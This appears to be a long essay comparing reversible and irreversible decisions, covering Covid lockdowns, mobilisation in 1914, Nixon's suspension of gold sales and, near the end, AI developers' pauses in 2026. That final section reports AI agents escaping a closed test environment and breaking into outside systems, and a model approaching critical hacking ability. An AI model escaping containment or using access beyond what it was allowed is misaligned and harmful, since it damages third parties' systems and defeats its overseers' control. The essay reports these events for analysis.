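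In that paper's simulations, short lockdowns delayed the peak of the second wave but barely changed its height or the total number of infections. More than 90 per cent of people in Britain could still catch the virus in September 2020, so it could resume spreading once a lockdown ended. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, doubted for similar reasons that a lockdown of one or two weeks would do more than postpone the peak. According to the minutes of the *Sixty ninth SAGE meeting on Covid 19*, advisers later compared a single round of mass testing to a circuit breaker because both lower the number of infected people without lowering R afterwards.

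A government can repeat a lockdown, but it may have to keep the country closed for much of the time. If cases halve in lockdown as fast as they double outside it, the country has to be locked down half the time to keep them level. If they double twice as fast as they halve, it has to be locked down two-thirds of the time. *Modelling the impact of shutdowns on resurging SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Canada* shows the trade-off between time in shutdown and illness. With a 28-day gap between shutdowns, the model country was shut for 233 days and 4.8 per cent of its people fell ill. With a 112-day gap, it was shut for 127 days and 15.5 per cent fell ill.

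Delaying a lockdown also makes it longer. If cases double every 7 days without a lockdown and halve every 14 days during one, each week of delay adds two weeks to the lockdown needed to bring cases down to a given level. Cases keep growing while a government waits for better evidence, whereas Kennedy hoped the quarantine would hold the situation steady. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* argues that keeping a measure in reserve while learning about a disease can be the best course, but that a fast epidemic leaves effectively no time for this until other measures have suppressed transmission.

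### Singapore's circuit breaker

Singapore closed most workplaces and its schools on 7 April 2020 and planned to reopen them after 4 May, according to Rediff's *Singapore extends lockdown to June 1* (2020). Two weeks in, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong extended the lockdown by four weeks, until 1 June.

By then, new cases in the general population had levelled off at fewer than 30 a day. But the country reported over 1,100 new cases on 21 April, nearly all of them among migrant workers who lived in crowded dormitories. The general lockdown could do little for these workers because they shared rooms.

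Lee (2020), in *PM Lee Hsien Loong on the COVID-19 situation in Singapore*, said the lockdown was extended mainly because officials could not trace the source of some infections. The number of these "unlinked" cases had not fallen, which suggested a hidden reservoir of infection. He wanted to bring daily cases down to single digits and to catch any spread from the dormitories early. He also feared reopening too soon and having to lock down again, as had happened in Hokkaido, Japan.

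The first lockdown had only an end date, but the extension added a condition. Lee promised only to consider easing some measures after 1 June if community cases had come down. He said that leaving the lockdown would also require reopening in small steps, far more testing, and phone apps to trace contacts faster. The government extended its support for firms and workers. To limit the loss of teaching, the education ministry moved the June school holidays forward to 5 May, as Mondaq's *Extension of circuit breaker period and stricter circuit breaker measures* describes.

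Singapore began to reopen on 2 June and let restaurants serve diners again from 19 June. Community cases stayed low, and the country had no second lockdown that year. Economic output in the second quarter was about 13 per cent lower than a year earlier, though the collapse in world trade would have badly hurt a small trading economy anyway. Most dormitory workers remained under restrictions well into 2021, able to leave their dormitories only for work and approved errands. Tests later showed that almost half of the dormitory workers had caught the virus by December 2020.

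### The option England declined

On 21 September 2020 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the UK government, discussed how to stop a second wave. Infections were growing by 2 to 7 per cent a day, and the latest data suggested they might be doubling in as little as a week. The advisers expected about 3,000 hospital admissions a day by the end of October, as many as at the April peak, unless the government acted quickly.

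*SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) shortlists five measures to consider for immediate introduction. The first was a circuit breaker, two or three weeks of staying at home under rules like those of late May. The others were working from home, a ban on visiting other households, closing pubs, restaurants and gyms, and moving university teaching online. The advisers had high confidence that no single measure would bring R below 1. They intended the circuit breaker to reduce infections and the other measures to hold R near 1 afterwards.

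Time was also short. Hospital admissions and deaths keep rising for two or three weeks after infections start to fall, so infections in the first week of October would largely determine admissions at the end of the month. A two-week lockdown could end before hospitals benefited.

Prime Minister Boris Johnson had already heard from both sides at a video meeting on 20 September about whether the government should intervene, according to *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (Johnson, 2023), his evidence to the public inquiry. The meeting included the epidemiologist John Edmunds, who favoured strong measures, and two Oxford academics sceptical of lockdowns, Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan. Byline Times (2021) reports that Heneghan had said on television that day that lockdowns slowed the virus only slightly before it resurged. It also cites reports that Health Secretary Matt Hancock, Cabinet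 Office minister Michael Gove and the adviser Dominic Cummings backed the circuit breaker, and that Chancellor Rishi Sunak opposed it.

Johnson chose weaker measures. Pubs and restaurants had to close at 10 p.m. from 24 September, although scientists had advised on 17 September that such curfews would probably have a marginal effect, according to the BBC's *Covid*. On 12 October he announced three tiers of local restrictions, and SAGE published its September advice a few hours later. Downing Street replied that it had taken "robust but targeted and proportionate" action, as the Inverness Courier's *Government ‘ignored scientists’ advice’ on lockdown last month* reported.

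There was a reasonable case for declining. Infection rates varied widely between regions, so a national lockdown would have closed businesses in places with few cases. The advisers themselves called the evidence on individual measures weak and thought the country might need several circuit breakers. They also judged that the national test-and-trace system was having only a marginal effect, so it was unclear what would hold R down after reopening. But these objections applied to a circuit breaker on its own, and SAGE had proposed one as part of a package.

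England went into a four-week lockdown on 5 November 2020, with schools open. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her findings on these decisions on 20 November 2025. In her statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she called the repetition of earlier failings in autumn 2020 "inexcusable". According to the report's summary, which a blogger called Owl (2025) reprinted in *Covid Inquiry*, Johnson repeatedly changed his mind and should have ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October. The November lockdown could then have been shorter and less severe, and "might conceivably have been avoided altogether".

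The likely length of the delay supports the first claim better than the second, that the lockdown could have been avoided entirely. If cases doubled every 7 to 14 days and halved every 14 days during a lockdown, a two-week lockdown in late September would have delayed the spread of infection by 21 to 28 days. Infections would then have reached the level that made Johnson act on 5 November between 26 November and 3 December. Avoiding the lockdown entirely would have required the rest of SAGE's package to work for months, even after the arrival of the Alpha variant, which spread faster and drove a rapid rise in cases that winter. In *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare*, Christina Pagel, a British mathematician who studies health care, goes further than the Inquiry's wording and reads its report as showing that the country could largely have avoided the second wave. Hallett estimated that an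 earlier lockdown in March 2020 would have saved about 23,000 lives in England, but neither her statement nor the summary gives a figure for the autumn.

Cummings accused the Inquiry of "rewriting history", the BBC reported, but the complaints it listed were chiefly about the expert advice of early 2020.

A later study, *Optimal health and economic impact of non-pharmaceutical intervention measures*, modelled about 50,000 combinations of one or two breaks in England in 2020, each lasting one to four weeks, and added up the health losses and economic costs. The best timing and strictness depended heavily on how much the government was willing to pay for a year of healthy life. A minister could therefore have accepted every epidemiological estimate and still disagreed with SAGE about what to do, but Johnson's government never published such a calculation to defend its choice.

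### The Welsh firebreak

Wales did lock down, but late. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that R was above 1 and that it needed more restrictions to keep hospitals from filling up, but it did not ask for modelling of a short lockdown until 11 October. On 18 October its technical advisers told the cabinet in *Fire Break* (Welsh Government, 2020) that Wales was "in material breach" of several warning thresholds agreed in the summer and would probably cross the rest within two or three weeks. They recommended a strict lockdown of two to three weeks. Crossing one of these thresholds only started a discussion, whereas crossing a stock exchange's threshold stops trading.

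Wales's First Minister, Mark Drakeford, announced a "short, sharp" lockdown, according to the Welsh Government's *National coronavirus firebreak to be introduced in Wales on Friday* (2020). It ran for 17 days, from 23 October to 9 November 2020, and closed non-essential shops, pubs and restaurants. Because it overlapped with the half-term holiday, younger pupils missed almost no school and older ones missed about a week.

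The weekly case rate fell from roughly 250 per 100,000 people to about 160 by the middle of November, a smaller drop than the halving in the example. It was rising again before the end of the month and passed 500 in December. Wales went back into lockdown on 20 December, less than six weeks after the firebreak ended. The government had replaced its local restrictions with looser national rules when the firebreak ended, and Alpha was spreading by December.

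Wales had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four UK nations from August to December 2020. Hallett blamed failed local restrictions, a late firebreak and the easing of restrictions faster than scientists had advised. Drakeford replied that his government had "acted in the best way that we were able", according to the BBC's *Delayed action before 2020 Christmas lockdown 'inexcusable'*. The late start mattered because a lockdown halves the number of cases it starts with. Had Wales begun the same 17-day lockdown on 9 October, when it had far fewer cases, they would have fallen to a much lower level.

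Northern Ireland provides a rough test of what happens when restrictions lapse briefly. Scientists advised a six-week intervention, but ministers chose four weeks from 16 October. Divided along party lines, ministers then extended the restrictions by a week, let them lapse for a week, and reimposed them for two. Cases rose by 25 per cent during the week without restrictions. At that rate, they would double in about three weeks, though other changes may have contributed to that week's rise. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures. Its cases grew more slowly and it avoided a national lockdown that autumn, so a short national lockdown was not the only way to gain time.

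### What lifting the order could not restore

All these governments could end a lockdown with an announcement, and they did. But some of the losses were permanent, or nearly so.

Lost schooling is the best-documented harm of these lockdowns. In a 2021 paper, Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared the test results of Dutch primary pupils before and after an eight-week closure in 2020. Pupils had fallen behind by about a fifth of a school year, the length of the closure, so on average they had learned little or nothing at home. The loss was up to 60 per cent larger for children whose parents had little education. In Britain, Luke Sibieta of the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated in February 2021 that children were losing at least half a year of normal schooling over the pandemic, which could reduce their lifetime earnings by £350 billion in total. He was arguing for spending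 on catch-up teaching, not against lockdowns, and the earnings estimate assumes that nobody makes up the loss.

These figures are mostly evidence against long closures. Singapore and Wales used school holidays to keep the loss small, and England kept its schools open in November. Supporters of the circuit breaker proposed in September can point out that English schools closed to most pupils from January to March 2021, after infections had got out of control. This is a strong argument if a circuit breaker would have prevented the later closure, but nobody can be confident that it would have, because the Alpha variant was spreading.

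The business losses were slower to appear. Company insolvencies in England and Wales fell by about a quarter in 2020, because the government paid furloughed workers' wages, lent firms money and restricted creditors' powers to wind them up. The wage payments alone cost about £70 billion. Insolvencies then climbed to a 30-year high in 2023, when firms also faced high energy prices and interest rates, so it is hard to say how many the lockdowns caused. The support made closures easier to reverse by shifting much of the loss from firms to taxpayers.

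Some of that loss would have happened without any order. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records of visits to American shops in spring 2020 and found that consumer traffic fell by 60 per cent, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. People were mostly staying away by choice. But critics of lockdowns argue from the same finding that an order saves few lives if people protect themselves anyway.

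The lowest estimate of lives saved comes from a 2022 review by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, who concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2020 had reduced Covid deaths by 0.2 per cent on average. Epidemiologists objected that the review counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown and excluded studies based on epidemic models. The economists later raised their average to about 3 per cent. At the other extreme, Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that the measures in 11 European countries had averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May 2020. They unrealistically assumed that nobody would have changed their behaviour without the measures.

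Neither number is much use for judging a fortnight's lockdown in October. It is more relevant that cases fell during the Welsh firebreak and rose after it. Voluntary caution is a difficult explanation for this, since people had no reason to become more careful on 23 October and less careful on 9 November. This is not enough to tell how many deaths Wales avoided in the end, because many of the infections the firebreak prevented in November may have happened in December instead.

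Governments could also use up public consent. SAGE warned in September that people might not respond as they had before. If each lockdown weakens the next, a government that uses one early loses part of an option it may need later. The evidence for this is modest. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) found in surveys from 14 countries that people kept their distance somewhat less as 2020 went on, while more of them wore masks. In Britain, other things damaged trust too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* mentions confusing rules that differed between regions, and allegations that ministers and advisers had broken them.

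### Waiting for a vaccine

In September 2020 SAGE described its aim as keeping infections low until a vaccine was available at scale, and expected restrictions to be needed for six to nine months. Nobody then knew whether a vaccine would work. The first results came on 9 November. The UK approved a vaccine on 2 December and began using it on 8 December.

By mid-January 2021 about 4 million people in the UK had received a first dose. Four weeks later the figure was 15 million, including most people in the groups that accounted for 88 per cent of Covid deaths. A 28-day delay at that point could give 11 million more people some protection before they were exposed to the virus. The same delay in October, before vaccination began, would have protected nobody by itself. It would have been useful only if the government could keep delaying infections until people were vaccinated.

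Planned breaks would have had to cover about 21 weeks, from 21 September to mid-February. If cases doubled every 14 days outside lockdown and halved every 14 days during it, England could have kept them level by spending about half of that time in lockdown. Once Alpha was spreading, the breaks would have had to take up more than half the time. England spent about ten weeks under national lockdown, four in November and six from early January. That is about as many weeks as planned breaks might have required, but infections were far higher throughout than the breaks were meant to allow.

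A lockdown can also give a country time to prepare things other than a vaccine. Singapore increased its testing from about 2,900 tests a day in early April 2020 to more than 8,000 by the end of the month, and it kept building capacity while people were at home. In the autumn, England's contact tracers were still having only a marginal effect, so a circuit breaker would have reduced the number of cases they had to trace without making them much better at tracing.

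The British government used a delay most effectively in the summer of 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading. Johnson had planned to lift England's last restrictions on 21 June but postponed this by four weeks. One vaccine dose prevented only about a third of symptomatic Delta infections, while two doses of the Pfizer vaccine prevented almost nine-tenths. During the delay, the number of people in the UK with two doses rose from about 30 million to 36 million. Most shops, pubs and schools were already open, so the delay mainly affected nightclubs, large events and weddings. Hospital admissions rose that summer but did not exceed about a quarter of their January peak.

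## Steps that were not undone: mobilisation in 1914 and the dollar's gold link in 1971

Kennedy could have called his ships home in 1962, and Boris Johnson could reopen England's pubs with an announcement. Leaders in July 1914 and August 1971 also believed, or at least claimed, that they could reverse some of their steps. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia mobilised his army while promising that it would not attack, and a day later Germany declared war on him. President Richard Nixon suspended the exchange of dollars for gold "temporarily", and none of his successors has restored it. Both men had the legal power to reverse their orders, but other governments, traders and voters responded in ways that made reversal dangerous, expensive or unattractive.

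### Mobilisation by railway

In 1914 the continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. To fight a large war they had to call up millions of reservists, equip them and carry them to the frontier by train. Staff officers had spent years working out which unit would travel on which line at which hour. Germany's plan called for about 11,000 trains over roughly two weeks. If a government changed the destination halfway through, it risked separating its men from their guns and food.

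Germany expected to fight Russia and France together, because the two were allies. Russia had long distances to cover and few railways, so it needed more than a month to assemble its full strength. The German General Staff therefore planned to send most of the army through neutral Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move the troops east. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, before the rest of the army had assembled.

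The Russian army could mobilise fully and then wait behind its border, but German mobilisation led straight into an invasion. Nicholas had some reason to think waiting was possible. During the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, Russia and Austria-Hungary had kept extra troops near their common border for months and then sent them home.

### The Halt in Belgrade

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to its throne, on 28 June 1914. On 23 July, with a promise of German support, it gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of harsh demands. Serbia accepted most of them. Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway and declared war on 28 July.

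Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read the Serbian reply that morning, after returning from a cruise. According to *The First World War*, a history of the last years of the Habsburg monarchy, he apparently remarked that it removed any reason for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the river from Austro-Hungarian territory, until Serbia carried out its promises. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, soon suggested something similar. The occupation would have satisfied the Austrian army's honour and given diplomats time. It also had a condition for withdrawal, and Austria-Hungary could still have advanced further if Serbia broke its word.

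Wilhelm's officials weakened the proposal. Yellin, a blogger who draws on Sean McMeekin's book *July 1914*, writes that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow had not woken the Kaiser to show him the Serbian reply, because they feared he would intervene before Austria-Hungary declared war. Bethmann passed the proposal to Vienna only that evening, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to restrain its ally. The following night, after Grey had warned that Britain might not stay out of a wider war, Bethmann pressed the Austrians to accept it.

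On 30 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, urged his Austrian counterpart to mobilise against Russia. When the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, saw both Moltke's advice and Bethmann's, he asked who was in charge in Berlin.

The Austrians had little interest in stopping in any case. They wanted to break Serbia's power, and feared that a partial success would leave them facing the same enemy a few years later. Their army was also not ready to occupy Belgrade and halt. It did not invade Serbia until 12 August, so for two weeks it would have had no troops there.

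### From general to partial mobilisation and back

Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector. On 24 July its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, proposed mobilising only the four military districts meant for a war with Austria-Hungary. He hoped to frighten Vienna without threatening Berlin. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the general staff for only a few months, agreed.

His subordinates were alarmed, because they had no plan for a partial mobilisation. The districts shared railway lines and reservists, so mobilising only some districts would disrupt a later general mobilisation. The proposal also left out the Warsaw district, which bordered Austria-Hungary as well as Germany. Sazonov saw partial mobilisation as a way to keep his choices open, but the generals thought it would leave them unable to defend the country against Germany.

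On 29 July, with Austrian guns shelling Belgrade, Nicholas approved a general mobilisation. That evening an officer was waiting at the main telegraph office in St Petersburg for clerks to transmit the order when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop him. Nicholas had just received a telegram from his cousin Wilhelm, who warned that Russian military measures would bring disaster and undermine his attempts to mediate. Nicholas ordered a partial mobilisation instead, and the clerks sent that order at about midnight.

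The change gained him almost nothing in Berlin. Bethmann had already warned Sazonov that any further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, and he had made no exception for measures aimed only at Austria-Hungary. Russia now faced the same risk as under general mobilisation, without the protection. On the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov spent about an hour with Nicholas and persuaded him to restore the first order. According to a daily record kept at the Foreign Ministry, Yanushkevich had said that once he had the Tsar's consent he would smash his telephone, so that nobody could make him cancel the order again.

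Russia's mobilisation order took effect on 31 July, and that day Kaiser Wilhelm and Tsar Nicholas sent each other telegrams that crossed. In the versions printed in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, Wilhelm wrote that Nicholas could still save the peace by stopping his military measures. Nicholas wrote that stopping them was "technically impossible", but promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. He was offering to restrain the troops once they reached the border, but Wilhelm wanted the mobilisation itself stopped.

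Germany gave Russia 12 hours to end all its measures. In its official account, excerpted in Vancouver Island University's *The July Crisis*, the German government said that no reply arrived and that Wilhelm therefore ordered mobilisation on 1 August. Germany declared war on Russia that evening.

### Moltke's refusal

Soon after Wilhelm signed the order, a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London. It seemed to say that Britain would stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce an armed crowd without supplies.

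Moltke was right that he had no plan ready, because in 1913 the General Staff had stopped updating its plan for a deployment to the east. Hermann von Staabs, a general and railway expert, argued in a book after the war that the railways could still have turned a large part of the army round. Moltke also objected on military grounds, because France had ordered mobilisation that afternoon and he did not trust the French to stay out once the German army had gone east.

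Wilhelm and Moltke agreed to let the trains continue west and to move the army east later if the British offer held. Wilhelm also stopped the division about to enter Luxembourg, over Moltke's protests, though a small party had already crossed the border. At about 11 p.m. he learned that the ambassador had misunderstood the British, and told Moltke to go ahead. Wilhelm had held back one division for a few hours with little disruption, but his generals had no alternative plan that he could order them to carry out.

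### Timetables or intentions

A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that none of the great powers had planned a general war in 1914, and that their railway schedules led them into one. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), which Kennedy read in the year of the missile crisis, gave many readers a similar impression.

Fritz Fischer had argued almost the opposite in 1961, that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a European war and that some of them wanted one before Russia grew too strong. There is good evidence that Moltke did. He told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better.

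In 1990 Marc Trachtenberg questioned Taylor's account on different grounds, arguing that the politicians understood well what mobilisation meant. German diplomats had told the Russians that it would lead to war, and Nicholas hesitated on 30 July because he believed them. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) Christopher Clark spread responsibility across several governments. He found that each regarded its own moves as forced and its opponents' as free. Some historians put more weight on individuals. According to the article *Now or never!*, Wilhelm had been less warlike in earlier crises than his reputation suggests, but his stance at two key moments in July 1914 made a fundamental difference.

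The events of those days fit the strict version of Taylor's argument badly. Nicholas cancelled a general mobilisation with a telephone call on 29 July. Bethmann made Moltke wait on 29 and 30 July, partly so that Russia would mobilise first and look like the aggressor. If he could delay for that reason, he could presumably also have delayed to keep the peace.

But the timetables help to explain why delay became unattractive. Even a German leader who did not want war would have lost part of his six weeks with each day he waited, much as an AI developer might fear losing its lead if it paused while a rival carried on. The General Staff had created that pressure by keeping only one plan. If Germany had kept a plan to defend its eastern border and wait, the Kaiser could have answered Russian mobilisation without invading anyone, but by August 1914 it was too late to write one.

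### Gold and the dollar before Camp David

Under the monetary system the Allies agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, most countries fixed their currencies to the dollar. The United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce, an arrangement officials called the gold window. By the late 1960s, foreigners held nearly $50 billion, while American gold reserves were worth about $10 billion (Irwin, 2012, *The Nixon Shock after Forty Years*). The United States could keep its promise only as long as most central banks did not ask to exchange their dollars for gold.

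Gowa (1983) explains in *The President, Policy Implementation, and the Short Road to Camp David* that European governments expected the United States to stop selling gold if they asked for much of it, so they mostly held on to their dollars. In January 1969 Arthur Burns, soon to become a White House adviser and later chairman of the Federal Reserve, forwarded Nixon a report that described the dollar as already inconvertible in practice, according to the Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary*.

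Treasury officials began detailed planning for a suspension in the spring of 1971. In the week beginning 9 August, foreign central banks had to buy about $3.7 billion to stop their currencies from rising. In his diary entry for 12 August, H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, noted the view that there was no panic but that "we're losing the initiative" (Nixon Library, *August 12, 1971*). The next day Nixon took his economic advisers to Camp David, the president's retreat in Maryland, and told them to keep the meeting secret.

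### Burns's case for waiting

The *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* (Haldeman, 1971) records that Nixon opened the meeting by saying that spectacular action was easy and that "the question is how to get out from under that action later on". His Treasury secretary, John Connally, then presented a plan to close the gold window, tax imports, freeze wages and prices, and cut some taxes.

Burns supported most of the package but wanted to leave the gold window open. He thought the freeze, the import tax and the spending cuts would "electrify the world" and end the flight from the dollar. He argued that closing the window would release forces that nobody could predict. It might hurt the stock market and world trade, and other countries might retaliate. He suggested sending Paul Volcker, the Treasury's under secretary for monetary affairs, abroad to negotiate new exchange rates. Nixon objected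 that speculators would start a run on the dollar. Burns replied that if they did, Nixon could close the window the next day.

Burns was pointing out that the government could close the gold window at any time but might never be able to reopen it. Kennedy had used the same reasoning when he chose to begin with a blockade.

Connally replied that they had no real alternative and only needed to talk as if they had one. He argued that the domestic measures would give them cover for closing the gold window, but that if they waited even a week they would be "in the hands of the money changers". Burns answered that the money changers were central bankers, who would not ask for gold if they approved of the other measures. Connally said that perhaps they wouldn't rush, but "they'll just nibble us to death".

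Others gave reasons that had less to do with a run. Nixon asked why he should go through so much at home and still leave the country exposed to foreigners' demands. Peter Peterson, his adviser on international economic policy, thought they would look timid if they left gold out and then had to add it. Herbert Stein of the Council of Economic Advisers argued that unions would be more willing to accept a wage freeze during an international crisis. Paul McCracken, the council's chairman, wanted to close the gold window to signal that the dollar's exchange rate would change.

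Connally never showed that waiting would have prevented the United States from closing the gold window. It sold gold only to foreign governments and central banks, so the Treasury could have refused a large request on the day it arrived. Waiting would still have made the step harder, because a president who closed the window in October under pressure from foreign creditors would have looked beaten and would have had no popular measures to announce alongside it. The advisers also believed a large request might be close. That Friday they heard that Britain wanted to exchange $3 billion for gold, though Irwin found that the message was garbled and that Britain had asked only for protection against a devaluation for part of its dollar holdings.

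### Nixon changes his mind

Irwin writes that Burns's position received no support at Camp David. Haldeman's diary suggests the position came closer to being adopted. On Friday evening Nixon told Haldeman that he leaned towards Burns's view on gold and wanted two other advisers to persuade Connally.

Nixon phoned Haldeman at 4.30 the next morning, waking him. He had been writing his speech, and now thought it might be good to close the gold window after all, to protect the dollar until he could negotiate a sound new system. Later that morning, according to the entry in the Nixon Library's *August 14, 1971*, he was "almost around to Connally's view" and planned to describe the suspension as temporary. Haldeman recorded no new argument for the change, only that Nixon was impressed by the scale of the programme as he set it out. By the afternoon Nixon had decided to close the window, and he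 met Burns to win his support.

On Sunday 15 August Nixon announced that he had told Connally to "suspend temporarily the convertibility of the dollar" (Nixon Foundation, *The Challenge of a Peacetime Economy*, 2014). Burns had feared for the stock market, but the Dow Jones index rose almost 4 per cent the next day.

### Three temporary measures

| Measure | Condition for ending it | What happened |
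|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent surcharge on imports | An end to "unfair" exchange rates | Nixon removed it in December 1971 |
| Freeze on wages and prices | 90 days | Other controls followed, and most ended in April 1974 |
| Suspension of gold sales to central banks | New agreement on the monetary system | The United States never resumed the sales |

At Camp David, Burns wanted to limit the surcharge to six months so that other countries would not see it as aggression. Connally refused to set a date because he wanted to use the surcharge to make Japan, West Germany and others raise the value of their currencies. Foreign governments had a strong interest in ending the surcharge and could offer revaluation in return.

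Even so, Nixon found the surcharge hard to give up. In a Harris poll, 71 per cent of Americans approved of it. When Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, suggested dropping it in September, Nixon said it was too popular to end without getting something in return. Connally thought it would give the United States more bargaining power the longer it lasted. Kissinger's staff thought the opposite and warned that American industries might soon demand to keep it for good. Denmark imposed a surcharge of its own in October, and Burns showed Kissinger a list of retaliatory measures that other countries were planning.

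Nixon settled the main terms with the French president, Georges Pompidou, in the Azores on 14 December. Four days later ministers meeting in Washington agreed to raise the yen by 16.9 per cent against the dollar and the mark by 13.57 per cent, and Nixon removed the surcharge within two days. Marginal Revolution's *Nixon’s ten percent import duty* (2024) quotes an argument that this bargain worked because other countries could change their exchange rates immediately and visibly, whereas American demands for better trade terms and more defence spending went largely unmet. The surcharge lasted only four months, too short for many firms to build their plans around it.

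The price freeze had far more support at home, and no foreign government was asking Nixon to end it. George Shultz, the budget director, had advised Nixon to decide how to stop the freeze before he started it. Nixon added that stopping it would be especially hard if it was working, and that he could not remove it without replacing it. Haldeman recorded that Nixon knew the freeze would not work and saw it as a question of timing. Eleven days after the announcement, a Nixon aide reported that Commerce Secretary Maurice Stans had "backed off his position of continuing the freeze" (Nixon Library, 1971).

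In November 1971 two new boards began to limit wage and price increases. Neither unions nor companies wanted to be limited while the other was free, so each had a reason to keep the controls on the other. Voters liked low inflation, and Nixon was standing for re-election the next year. Irwin notes that Nixon was also pressing Burns for lower interest rates to help him win. Easier money added to demand while the controls held prices down, so ending the controls became more painful. Greece's limits on cash withdrawals built up pressure in the same way.

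Nixon loosened the controls in January 1973. Prices rose quickly, and in June he froze them again, this time for 60 days. Farmers who could not cover the cost of feed killed their chicks, and some goods disappeared from shops. Congress let most of the controls lapse in April 1974, but limits on oil prices lasted until 1981.

According to The Foreign Service Journal (2022), the suspension of gold sales was supposed to last until negotiators had reset the price of gold and the exchange rates. Volcker at first thought he could negotiate new rates within a month or two. On 2 November Nixon told his advisers to presume that there would be no return to convertibility. In December the ministers agreed on new exchange rates and a gold price of $38 an ounce, but the United States did not resume selling gold.

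France wanted the link back but could do little to force the United States to agree. The American government no longer had to shape its interest rates or foreign policy around other countries' demands for gold, so it had little reason to restore the link. Foreign central banks also made restoring it harder by buying dollars to hold their currencies down. Japan's reserves rose by $2.7 billion, or 30 per cent, in the week after Nixon's speech. If the United States had started exchanging dollars for gold again, it would have faced even larger claims on the same stock of gold.

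The new exchange rates did not last either. Britain let the pound float in June 1972, and that September the International Monetary Fund set up a committee to redesign the system, according to the Office of the Historian's *Press Release*. By March 1973 the main currencies were floating. In May gold passed $100 an ounce on the open market, so any government allowed to buy it from the Treasury at the official price could have more than doubled its money. In 1976 the Fund's members agreed to abolish the official price.

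Burns had been right that closing the gold window would be hard to undo, but keeping it open would probably have gained only a few months. According to Gowa, Volcker had told a colleague in mid-July that they could get through that weekend and perhaps the next two, "but not much further".

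## Pauses that AI companies made in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each halted parts of their work for days or weeks. Nixon never resumed the gold sales he said he was suspending temporarily, but both companies had strong commercial reasons to restart and a simple technical way to do it. They were less sure how many months of their lead over their closest rivals they would lose while paused.

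### What a developer can take back

A developer builds a large AI model in stages. During pretraining, software processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. For a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, this can take tens of thousands of chips running for months. Next, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Many of these tasks let the model run code or use other tools, so a mistake at this stage can affect real computer systems. The developer also tests the model, uses it internally for research and programming, and may eventually release it to customers.

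Some of these steps are much easier to undo than others.

| Step | How the developer can undo it | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Stop, and resume later from a saved copy | The lost time |
| Internal use | Cut off staff access and automated access | Research and code that the model has already produced |
| Online release | Withdraw the model | Use that people have already made of its answers |
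| Publication or theft of the weights | No way to do so | Every copy that others hold |

Training software regularly saves copies of the model, so engineers can stop a run and resume it weeks later from the last copy. In the meantime, the developer can use the chips for other work. Withdrawing an online model is nearly as simple, since customers reach it through the developer's own computers. But a rival may already have trained another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

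Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a model for anyone to download. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put off the launch for the second time in four weeks to allow more safety tests, because OpenAI could not retract the weights afterwards. OpenAI published them that August. The theft of a model's weights is also irreversible, and the company may not notice it.

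Even a training run can do permanent harm if the model acts on the outside world, because stopping the run doesn't undo a break-in. In the 2026 pauses, the companies accepted a reversible delay to lower the risk of a break-in, theft or misuse that they couldn't reverse.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was not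 involved in the July break-ins.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had slowed work on Astra and told the White House. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on.

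*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. Immediately after the break-ins, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could resume. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run without giving a restart date.

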